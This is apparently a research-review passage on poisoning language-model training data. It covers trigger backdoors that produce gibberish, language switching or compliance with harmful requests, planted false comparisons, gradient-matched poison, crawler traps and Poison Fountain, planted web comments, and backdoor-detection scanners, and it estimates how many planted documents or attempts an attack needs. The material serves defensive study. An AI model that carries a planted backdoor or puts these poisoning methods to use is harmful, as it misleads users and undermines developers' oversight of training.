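That person might lose more than the newspaper's article. A chatbot with web search often puts text from several pages into one input, and the trigger on any of them could spoil the whole reply, including the parts drawn from other sites. But the user isn't misled into believing something false, can see at once that something has gone wrong, and can try again without search or open the pages directly. Anthropic describes the behaviour as low-stakes, which seems fair for a person at a keyboard but less clearly so for software that summarises documents automatically,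 where the failure could go unnoticed for a while.

The publisher could not keep the phrase private either, since it would have to appear on public pages. Anyone who recognised it could put it in a product review or a comment under somebody else's article and make that page unusable for the chatbot. But the developer could also read the phrase and easily delete it from fetched text. Such a trigger would probably be most useful to an attacker before anyone noticed it.

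It is also uncertain how well the attack would work on real web pages. In the tests, the trigger came directly after a short instruction. On a fetched page, it might be in the middle of thousands of words of ordinary text, with other pages after it, and the researchers did not test this.

Graf and colleagues also describe a more hostile use, in which the attacker stops people from getting useful answers on a topic by choosing a trigger phrase they already type. If the phrase were the name of a medicine, patients who asked about its side effects would receive nonsense. This should be harder than planting a backdoor with an invented trigger, because many ordinary pages mention the medicine.

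The expected attackers in belief manipulation are companies and individuals who would profit from chatbots recommending their products, and people who want to shift public opinion with misinformation. The harm to a user depends on the question. A biased answer about Netflix and Amazon Prime Video may cost someone a month's subscription, while a biased comparison of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines could affect a medical decision. Companies whose products are unfairly rated worse would also lose customers and might never learn why.

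A small bias could still be useful to an attacker. If poisoning changed a chatbot's recommendation in 5% of a million conversations about printers, 50,000 people would get different advice, and each would see only a normal-looking answer.

### From the experiment to a commercial chatbot

The models in the study received only about 5% of OLMo's full training, so they were less capable. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on the eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the study's model scored 53%, hardly better than guessing.

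The short training matters most for the false facts. These models knew very little, so they had few correct beliefs for the planted text to overcome and may have been unusually easy to mislead. A fully trained model would read about 20 times as much genuine text on how large Texas is. At a fixed poisoning rate, it would also read 20 times as many planted claims, so the net effect is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues leave the role of training length to future work. The concern is smaller for the gibberish trigger, which genuine text does not contradict.

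Post-training was also simpler than in a commercial model, with SFT and DPO on two public datasets and no reinforcement learning. The simpler post-training may not have made much difference for backdoors, since *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later found that some backdoors planted in pretraining survived SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Those models are still small, and the study did not cover false beliefs.

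The researchers also added the planted documents to a dataset that had already been cleaned, so the documents were never filtered. Zhang and colleagues expect the fluent comparisons, unlike the random characters, to pass most filters, but Graf and colleagues point out that documents with obvious chat labels are easy to find and remove.

Deduplication could be a bigger obstacle for the planted comparisons. The 100 pairs with 40 questions each give 4,000 different exchanges. At 100 tokens each, a generous estimate, they total 400,000 tokens, so filling a budget of 100 million tokens would take about 250 copies of every exchange. If each copy was a separate document, a pipeline that removed exact duplicates would keep one copy of each exchange in each of the five chat templates. That would leave about 2 million tokens, or 0.002% of the dataset. The researchers tested belief manipulation only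 at a rate 50 times higher.

Academic researchers cannot afford to repeat the experiment at commercial scale, but the companies that train the largest models could run a version of it at little extra cost. Zhang and colleagues propose that these companies plant harmless backdoors in a large training run, at several poisoning rates, and check at the end which ones still work. A company would know every trigger it had planted, so it could directly measure how full-length training and real post-training affect the backdoors. It could also test methods for finding backdoors by giving the model to a team that had not seen the triggers.

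## 250 documents for every model size tested: the 2025 experiment

The 2024 experiment could not show whether the share or the number of planted documents matters, because every model was trained on the same amount of text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained larger models on more text while keeping the number of planted documents fixed.

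### The 72 models

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the data for each combination, and trained each of the resulting 24 versions with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

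The researchers reused the gibberish trigger from the 2024 experiment but left out the imitation chats. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers didn't need the chat format because they tested the 72 pretrained models directly, without turning them into chatbots. They chose gibberish partly because a model that can only continue text can already produce it, whereas a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests can't be measured until the chatbot has learned to refuse them.

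To score a model, the researchers had it continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once unchanged and once with the trigger added at the end. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, because at that point the text was noticeably worse.

### What 100, 250 and 500 documents did

With 100 planted documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In Anthropic's charts, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, raising perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

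The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoning rates were tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 planted tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% for the largest model

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

If success depended on the share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed thousands for the largest:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
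|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

The attack worked with 250 and 500 planted documents but not with 100. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be lower than 250. Training curves for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models show the gibberish starting after about 100 to 125 planted documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 in total. The runs with 100 documents may therefore have stopped just short of a working backdoor.

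It's also unclear whether documents are the right unit. All the planted documents came from the same recipe, so the number of documents and the number of planted tokens rose together. The results of the 2024 and 2025 experiments fit together well when measured in tokens:

| Planted tokens | Experiment | Did the gibberish trigger work? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Zhang and colleagues | Not clearly |
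| 168,000 | Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | No |
| 420,000 | Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | Zhang and colleagues | Yes |

This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used short chats, probably thousands of them for the lowest dose that worked, and tested finished chatbots. But it suggests that an attacker who can only plant short texts would need many more than 250. Anthropic also says that length can partly substitute for number, since an attacker who was sure of getting one web page into the training data could make that page longer. Neither experiment varied document length to test this.

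### Why the number could matter more than the share

An invented trigger appears only on the planted pages, so extra clean text may do little to weaken its link to gibberish. If the phrase is on 250 planted pages, gibberish follows it in all 250 cases, even after the developer adds a trillion tokens of clean text.

This explanation is a hypothesis that a reader proposed in a comment on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a blog post by Draganov, Dur and colleagues. The reader argued that clean text without the trigger does not counteract the backdoor. Results from the models trained on half and double the usual amount of data are consistent with this. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents, whether the dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

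The model also has to retain what it learned from one planted document until it reaches the next. On average, about one billion tokens of other text separated consecutive planted documents in the largest model's training data, compared with 48 million in the smallest model's. Training on that text changes the same weights and could gradually erase the link between the trigger and gibberish.

In the 2025 experiment, the larger models also had more clean text, which diluted the poisoned documents further. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may make up for this because they learn from fewer examples, so the two effects could have roughly cancelled out. Earlier studies give some support, though they tested fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small dataset, rather than pretraining. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), a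 poisoned model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) also found that larger models picked up harmful behaviour faster on average, although Google's Gemma 2 models probably showed the opposite pattern.

Training software processes data in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues put more planted documents into each batch, the attack needed more documents in total. They also suspect that the attack requires a minimum number of successive adjustments on batches containing poison, however much poison each batch contains. If 250 documents are scattered at random over a long training run, nearly all fall into different batches, so nearly every one contributes to a separate adjustment.

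### Switching from English to German

Producing random characters takes no skill, so the researchers also tested a backdoor that requires coherent text. After the trigger, the model was supposed to switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family whose developers published copies saved at many points during training, so they could resume pretraining partway through instead of doing a full run.

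The researchers started from the halfway point of training and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. They measured the backdoor's success rate as the share of continuations that switched to German after the trigger. This again depended mainly on how many planted documents the model had trained on. At lower rates the model took longer to reach a given number of planted documents, but the extra clean text it trained on made little difference.

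The amount of earlier clean training didn't matter much either. The researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of planted documents. Within four batches, all three had learned the backdoor well. Four batches contain about 4,100 documents, 16 times as many as in the gibberish experiment, but produce only four adjustments. This would fit the hypothesis about adjustments, though the planted behaviour and the training settings also differed.

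Similar results came from fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished chatbot from Meta, on datasets of different sizes to plant a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Here *n* is the total number of training examples and *β* is the number of poisoned ones. The formula gives a success rate of 80% with about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. A hundred times as much data would require only about four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit their results about as well.

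The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on how the model is trained. When the researchers planted the language switch in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo using 1,000 examples, they needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. The learning rate controls how strongly each batch changes the weights. For attacks through the public web, these results are mainly further evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

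### Further training on clean text

The researchers then continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text to see how long the language switch would last. The success rate fell slowly. In one run, each doubling of the clean training removed about the same number of percentage points, so the decline slowed as training continued.

The way the poison was mixed into the data also affected how the backdoors faded. Three backdoors that began with nearly perfect success rates faded at different speeds, and one that initially dropped faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 batches. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which way of mixing makes a backdoor last longest.

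These tests were short. The main comparison used at least 1,700 clean batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens, little more than 1% of Pythia's full training. Much longer clean training might remove the backdoor completely. In the fine-tuning tests, 100,000 clean examples reduced a backdoor planted at the start to almost nothing.

The 72 gibberish models had no such clean period, because the planted documents were scattered throughout their training. Some models, like Olmo 3, finish their training on selected text. Those final stages would act as clean training if the selection removed the planted pages, but the experiment does not show how much of the backdoor would remain.

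### From a pretrained model to a chatbot

Souly and colleagues say they did not assess how well their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, so the experiment did not test whether 250 documents can poison a finished chatbot.

The researchers ran a small test of whether further training could remove the language-switch backdoor. After planting it in Pythia, they trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. But these examples taught the models the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could write them only for behaviour that safety training already targets, such as complying with harmful requests.

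Zhang and colleagues found that triggers for gibberish output survived ordinary SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with at least a million planted tokens. Nobody has shown the same for a 13-billion-parameter model with 420,000 planted tokens. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested pretraining backdoors and found that they survived clean post-training more often in larger models.

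The tested models are also much smaller in scale than commercial ones. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as the largest model tested. In a dataset of that size, 250 of these documents would make up about 0.000007% of the text. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold as models grow, or whether it will hold for more complex behaviour.

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger training datasets include more sites where an attacker could publish, while the number of documents needed stays nearly the same. Anthropic adds that attackers have more trouble getting any text they control into the training data than producing enough documents. Both points can be true, since an attacker would have to publish far more than 250 pages for 250 to end up in the data.

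### Why 250 pages won't shorten the Nile

A false claim about a well-covered subject lacks the trigger's advantage, because the number of pages that contradict it grows with the dataset. If 250 planted pages listed the Yangtze as longer than the Nile and 10,000 genuine pages listed it as shorter, a model that simply matched these frequencies would give the false answer 2.4% of the time (250 ÷ 10,250). Doubling the genuine text would reduce that to 1.2% (250 ÷ 20,250), but the rate for an invented trigger would stay at 100%, because only the planted pages contain it. Real models don't just count pages, but the example shows why more clean text should weaken a false claim and not a trigger. The success of a false claim depends on the planted pages' share of the text on that subject, so a little-covered subject may be almost as easy to poison as an invented phrase.

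Some experimental evidence supports the difference. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 to favour Catholicism in all its conversations, with no trigger. They asked the model to name its favourite things and counted how often it answered "Catholicism". When poisoned examples made up 40% of the training data, 2,000 of them worked as well as 4,000.

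This result came from fine-tuning on data with a very large share of poisoned examples, none of which openly mentioned Catholicism, so it is not direct evidence about the effect of false claims on web pages. Nobody has repeated the 72-model experiment with a false belief, so there is not yet a good reason to apply the 250-document figure to misinformation or product recommendations.

### Filtering, and poison without the planted behaviour

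Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the planted text first and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, so the experiment did not test whether filtering the dataset would catch the gibberish.

If a model answers a strange phrase with a strange reply, a more targeted filter might delete documents that contain both, but it could miss some attacks. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn such a reply from text in which the phrase and the reply never appear together.

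Their method relies on the way training changes a model. Every passage pushes the model's weights in a particular direction, which researchers call the gradient, and two passages with different wording can push in similar directions. Bouaziz and colleagues chose a secret prompt and a secret reply, both made of random tokens, and calculated the direction *g* in which training on this pair would push a model. They then had a computer search for 64 other texts, with directions *g*₁ to *g*₆₄, that made this quantity as large as possible:

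cos(*g*, *g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*₆₄)

The cosine is 1 if the combined push of the 64 texts has the same direction as the push from the secret pair, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Training a model on these texts should therefore change it roughly as if the secret pair had been in its data.

The researchers tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which 0.003% were planted. They gave each model the secret prompt and measured how many of the secret reply's tokens were among its 20 most likely predictions. The share was 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest, compared with about 0.04% by chance. These figures were the same after further training on a billion clean tokens.

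The amount of planted text again mattered more than its share of the dataset. Bouaziz and colleagues doubled the dataset twice, halving the poisoning rate each time to keep the planted text at about 150,000 tokens. The score stayed at 25% after the first doubling and fell only to 20% after the second.

The researchers developed the method for publishers who want to prove that a company trained on their data, but they acknowledge that an attacker could use it too. Such an attack would be easy to stop for now, because the planted texts are word salad and a public quality classifier from Nvidia marked all of them as low quality. The examples printed in the paper also repeat fragments of the secret reply, so a search for odd recurring strings might find them. The study shows that deleting every document that contains the planted behaviour is not always enough to prevent it. The researchers left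 the question of whether such poison can be hidden in readable text to future work.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

If planted text gets past the filters, the developer can still examine the trained model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft describe a scanner that developers can use without knowing the trigger or what it does. It uses the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples.

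The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Poisoned models often recite their planted examples at this point, trigger included. The software collects strings that recur in these outputs and tries out pieces of them as possible triggers. It looks for three signs:

- The model processes the suspected trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
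- The model's output becomes much more predictable.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the suspected trigger.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one 270-million-parameter model, a single token from the trigger set it off about half the time. According to TechForge's *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

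The detection method in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) would probably do worse on the backdoor from the 72 models. The paper explains that the method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed reply, whereas a trigger that causes gibberish makes the output less predictable. The test models had also learned their backdoors from fine-tuning examples in a chat format, and prompting with a marker from that format may not make a model reproduce web pages it saw once in pretraining.

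Another approach is to search for inputs that produce a particular bad behaviour. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, fine-tuned backdoors into a few hundred models and assumed the defender knew the attacker's goal. A standard search method, which changes the input step by step to make the bad behaviour more likely, found many phrases that made the models misbehave but never the planted trigger. A method that measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights involved in refusing requests recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

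The researchers also tried about 12,000 tokens one at a time, which often found the trigger when it was a single token. A developer who suspects a gibberish backdoor could do the same and watch for a jump in perplexity, though this method can find only very short triggers.

Some methods find strings similar to a trigger but not the trigger itself. For one poisoned version of Llama 2, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked strings resembling the trigger highest, but none set off the backdoor. A developer could use these strings to decide what kind of phrase to investigate, but not to identify the exact phrase to block.

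Once a developer knows the trigger, examining the model's internal activity can help them suppress the planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' activity down into separate features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off certain features suppressed the planted behaviour, but these were not always the ones that detected the trigger. The researchers needed prompts containing the trigger to find any of these features.

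No one seems to have caught a real attack of this kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviewed the public record and found no confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model. This is weak evidence that none exists, because scanners such as Microsoft's need the model's files, and the companies behind the most widely used chatbots don't release theirs.

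## Website owners who feed nonsense to AI crawlers

Some website owners openly try to poison models by serving worthless text to AI companies' crawlers, hoping that models trained on it will get worse in general. This method is cruder than planting a backdoor and requires no secret phrase, but it probably takes far more text.

### Mazes for crawlers

A crawler discovers pages by following the links on pages it has already fetched. A crawler trap makes up a page for any address the crawler requests and fills it with links to more such addresses, so the crawler never runs out of pages. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* described a trap called Nepenthes. Its pseudonymous developer released it for website owners who want to protect their pages or waste the crawlers' time and computing power.

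Nepenthes can also feed crawlers "Markov babble". To generate it, a program records which words follow each word in a sample text, then picks each new word at random from those that followed the previous one. The result looks normal for a few words at a time but means nothing. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, Nepenthes's developer warns users that it is aggressive malware and that crawlers can get stuck in it for months.

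Gergely Nagy, a programmer, took up the idea after AI crawlers had used nearly all of his server's bandwidth. His program, Iocaine, is named after an undetectable poison in *The Princess Bride*. It works with software that sits in front of a website, sending suspected crawlers to the garbage and everyone else to the real pages. Nagy told Ars Technica that Iocaine immediately got rid of about 94% of the bot traffic to his site.

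That helps Nagy's server, but it isn't evidence of any effect on the models. The documentation for iocaine 1.0.0 described a tool "purely about generating garbage", while that for iocaine 3.5.1 presents it mainly as a way to reduce the load from crawlers without bothering ordinary visitors. Nagy still told Open Source Security (2026) of a "crusade" to make crawler operators' lives miserable.

### Poison Fountain

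Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, targets the models themselves. Its organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. In a statement quoted by Briefly's *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, they say they are doing this because they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species".

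Futurism reported that the members work for major American AI companies. The claim comes from a single person who spoke to The Register, a technology news site, and asked for anonymity.

The same Register story, excerpted in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, traces the project to Anthropic's October 2025 research, which it says showed that a few malicious documents can "degrade model quality". This overstates the result, because the experiment made models produce gibberish after one invented phrase and did not show general damage. Someone who wants to damage a model's overall quality can't count on 250 documents, or any fixed number, being enough.

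Other programmers have built tools around the project. Miasma is a crawler trap that combines Poison Fountain's text with endless links back to itself. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is an unaffiliated add-on for the forum software Discourse. By default, it lists its poisoned pages in robots.txt, a website's file telling crawlers which pages to avoid. This seems fair to developers whose crawlers obey the file, but it also means the add-on can only harm models whose developers ignore it.

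There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain, Nepenthes or Iocaine has made any released model worse.

### A billion requests for a fake company's website

Crawlers will collect large amounts of worthless text. *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026) describes a fictional company's website with tens of billions of possible pages. When a crawler requests an address, the site assembles a page from lists of ready-made text, and it returns the same page if the crawler requests that address again. Silvers published a valid robots.txt file and did not slow or block any crawler.

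In five months, the site answered a billion requests for 969 million different addresses. Some of the largest visitors were:

| Crawler | Requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI's GPTBot | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic's ClaudeBot | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| Amazonbot | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta's ExternalAgent | 32.6 million | 1 |

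The requests that Silvers attributes to Alibaba were disguised as visits from Chrome users arriving from Google. A low number in the last column doesn't prove that a crawler ignored the site's rules, because a company can download the file once and reuse it.

Nearly all of the worthless pages served to OpenAI went to GPTBot, the crawler that gathers its training data. GPTBot made about 150.7 million requests, while OpenAI's search crawler made 170,080 and ChatGPT itself made 9,274.

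If GPTBot's pages were as long as the average page in Olmo 3's pool of web text, they would contain:

150.7 million × 840 ≈ 127 billion tokens

That is about 1.3% of 10 trillion tokens, the lower end of the range OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra's training text. If a developer kept all of it, the text one person served with donated computing power would make up a noticeable share of a commercial dataset.

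A developer would be very unlikely to keep these nonsense pages in its training data. Pages assembled from the same lists share long passages, which deduplication can remove, and quality filters are designed to discard pages of little value. Silvers measured what crawlers fetched, but not what developers kept or what any model learned.

### Nonsense without a trigger

Even nonsense that gets through the filters may not have the effect its publisher wants, because without an invented trigger it must compete with all the clean text in the dataset.

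The model also learns from context, so training on a page of Markov babble mostly teaches it that babble tends to follow babble. A user's question about bread looks nothing like that page, so the model is unlikely to answer it with babble. Fluent errors are a more serious problem because they look like ordinary text, though each one mainly affects what the model learns about its own subject. Silvers mentions one source, the *Journal of Astrological Big Data Ecology*, which publishes fictional scholarly articles to try to poison training data and search results.

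An owner who only wants to keep a chatbot from using a page could add a refusal string, which is text that can make a model refuse to answer when it appears in the model's input. This doesn't require influencing the model's training. A blocking document is designed so that a search system will retrieve it for a particular question and the model will then decline to answer, even though other retrieved pages contain the information.

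Both methods work through retrieval, so clean text in the training data doesn't dilute them. But unlike a trigger learned during training, they work only when the chatbot fetches the page.

### How damage grows with the poisoning rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the general kind of damage that Poison Fountain's organisers hope for. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with planted chats. The chat replies were random characters in one version of the experiment and French translations of English documents in the other. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean model of the same size on the same number of tokens and compared the two on unseen clean text.

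They expressed the damage as the relative rise in perplexity:

Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model ÷ perplexity of clean model) − 1

If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one has 21, Δ is 0.05, or 5%. Halder and colleagues found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the poisoning rate, *C* scales the damage, and *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the rate falls. A tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage if *a* is 1, and a hundredth if *a* is 2.

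A simple argument suggests that *a* should be 2. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number *x*, and its error on clean text is ½*hx*², a bowl with its lowest point at zero. Training on clean text takes the model to the bottom. Poison pulls it sideways with a strength of *εg*, so it settles at about *x* = −*εg*/*h* instead. Its error on clean text is then:

½*h* × (*εg*/*h*)² = *ε*²*g*²/(2*h*)

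The damage grows with the square of the poisoning rate because the error curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change in the model's parameters hardly raises the error. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for models with many parameters, as long as the error is smooth and training on clean text reaches the minimum.

In their experiments, however, *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. They suggest this is because real training stops early. A real model can change in millions of directions. It quickly reaches the bottom in the steep ones but has barely moved in the flattest ones when training ends.

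In their account, the clean error still left to remove after training time *T* shrinks as *T*^(−*β*), while the displacement caused by the poison grows as *T*^*γ*. This produces one kind of damage proportional to *εT*^(*γ*−*β*) and another proportional to *ε*²*T*^(2*γ*). The two are about equal when *T* is proportional to *ε*^(−1/(*β*+*γ*)). Putting that time into either expression gives:

*a* = 2*β*/(*β* + *γ*)

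This is always below 2. But the formula applies only if training ends near that time, which Halder and colleagues assume without demonstrating. They present the explanation only as plausible.

### From 1% poison to 0.001%

The exponent *a* matters a great deal to anyone who can plant only a little text. Suppose a dataset with 1% poison raises a model's perplexity by 5%, from 20 to 21. At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, there is 1,000 times less poison, and the damage is smaller by a factor of 1,000^*a*.

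| Exponent *a* | Basis for the exponent | Rise in perplexity at 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The bowl argument | 0.000005% |
| 1.13 | The early-stopping theory, with a measured value | 0.002% |
| 1 | The value early in training | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | A simplified model with little data per parameter | 0.16% |

The figure of 1.13 comes from a simpler version of the formula, *a* = 2 − 2/(2 + *α*), where *α* describes how common the nearly flat directions are. Halder and colleagues measured *α* at about 0.3 in a model with 168 million parameters, which gives 2 − 2/2.3 ≈ 1.13. The result is only a rough guide, because the simpler formula depends on several further assumptions and is meant for larger models.

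The value of 0.5 comes from a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, clean examples average out the poison when many of them inform each parameter, but when only a few do, a single poisoned example can throw a parameter far off. With one setting of the model, the exponent is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The researchers therefore warn that the power law they observed may not hold at very low poisoning rates. Small doses could do more damage than the law predicts, although even the highest figure in the table is a rise of less than 0.2 per cent.

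Halder and colleagues were looking for general damage, so they used higher poisoning rates than the trigger studies, in which 0.001% or less was enough.

Poisoning 1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset would take 100 billion tokens, or about 120 million pages of average length. If one page in a hundred got through the filters, website owners would have to get crawlers to download 12 billion pages, about 12 times as many as Silvers served in five months. They would have to do this for each developer they wanted to affect.

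The comparison with Poison Fountain is imperfect because all of the planted chats contained a trigger. A model could learn to produce gibberish only when a prompt contains the trigger, which would limit the damage to its other output. Nonsense without a trigger might do more harm at the same rate. Perplexity is also an average over many kinds of text, so a small overall rise could hide a large rise on one obscure subject.

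### The owners' case and the replies

Website owners mainly complain that AI companies use their work without paying for it, which Miasma's documentation calls stealing, and that crawlers strain their servers. At its busiest, Silvers's site received about 1,500 requests a second, and the traffic attributed to Alibaba overwhelmed the server. Crawlers also strained Nagy's server, although he, unlike Silvers, had not invited them.

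Some supporters see poisoning as a way to make AI companies pay for data. In a Hacker News discussion titled *Poison Fountain*, one commenter compared it to copy protection, with companies getting poisoned data unless they paid for the real data. Another replied that the project's website simply presents AI as a threat and doesn't read like such an offer. A third argued that even a temporary setback for AI would allow time for other action.

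The most practical objection is that developers already filter their data. Large companies have the resources to remove obvious nonsense, and good reason to do so anyway, since the web is full of spam. Smaller developers and university researchers have fewer people to check what they collect, so text meant to poison the largest companies' models could harm theirs more.

If the poison did work, it would harm users first. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". A programmer given faulty code or a patient given a wrong answer would have had no part in the dispute over crawling. People who regard AI as a threat to humanity may accept that harm, but it is harder to justify for an owner complaining about bandwidth or payment.

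The case that crawler traps protect servers is stronger, because Nagy saw a large and immediate drop in traffic. But this is one owner's account of a single website, and Silvers found that his endless supply of pages attracted more crawling. Some bots came back as soon as his site recovered from an outage.

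## Planted comments followed through a training pipeline: the 2026 study

A crawler trap serves nonsense from its owner's website, so a developer who notices it can block that site. Planted comments are harder to deal with because strangers can post them on other people's pages, below articles the developer may well want to keep. One person with a form-filling program can also put the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites.

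In July 2026, Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published a study in which they followed planted comments from the submission form to the filtered training data. In earlier studies, researchers had altered a known source, such as Wikipedia, or put planted text straight into a dataset. Graf and colleagues compare the method to propaganda on social media, where networks of automated accounts repeat a message until many people have seen it, except that web crawlers are the first to read the planted comments.

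### From the comment form to the training data

The researchers estimate the inclusion probability by multiplying the chances of passing three steps, each calculated only for pages that passed the step before:

P(inclusion) = P(page carries comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

First, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl for the code of known comment systems and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

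The researchers replaced the existing comments on saved copies of web pages with planted ones, each a question and answer totaling about 38 words. They used saved copies instead of posting on real websites because posting could have harmed the sites and their users. They then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1 million |
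|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages, so the whole calculation is:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its own measurements multiply to 0.13%.

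These filters judge whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, not much less than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the comments did not get through significantly more often. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia got through with a score about 300 times the minimum for its topic, since the quality classifier doesn't check facts either.

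The 0.13% applies to one pipeline, and others could give quite different results. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compared three extraction programs, each followed by the same filters, and found that 61% of the pages that survived did so with only one of the three. The strictness of the filters also matters. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the full pipeline for DCLM-Baseline, another open dataset, keeps 2.1% of the original text, while stopping after the rule-based cleaning would keep 13%. It also found that low-quality text harms models surprisingly little, so a developer running short of data might loosen the filters, which would let in more planted comments.

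### What 190,000 attempts would involve

Souly and colleagues had found that 250 planted documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting 250 pages with planted comments into the data would take:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

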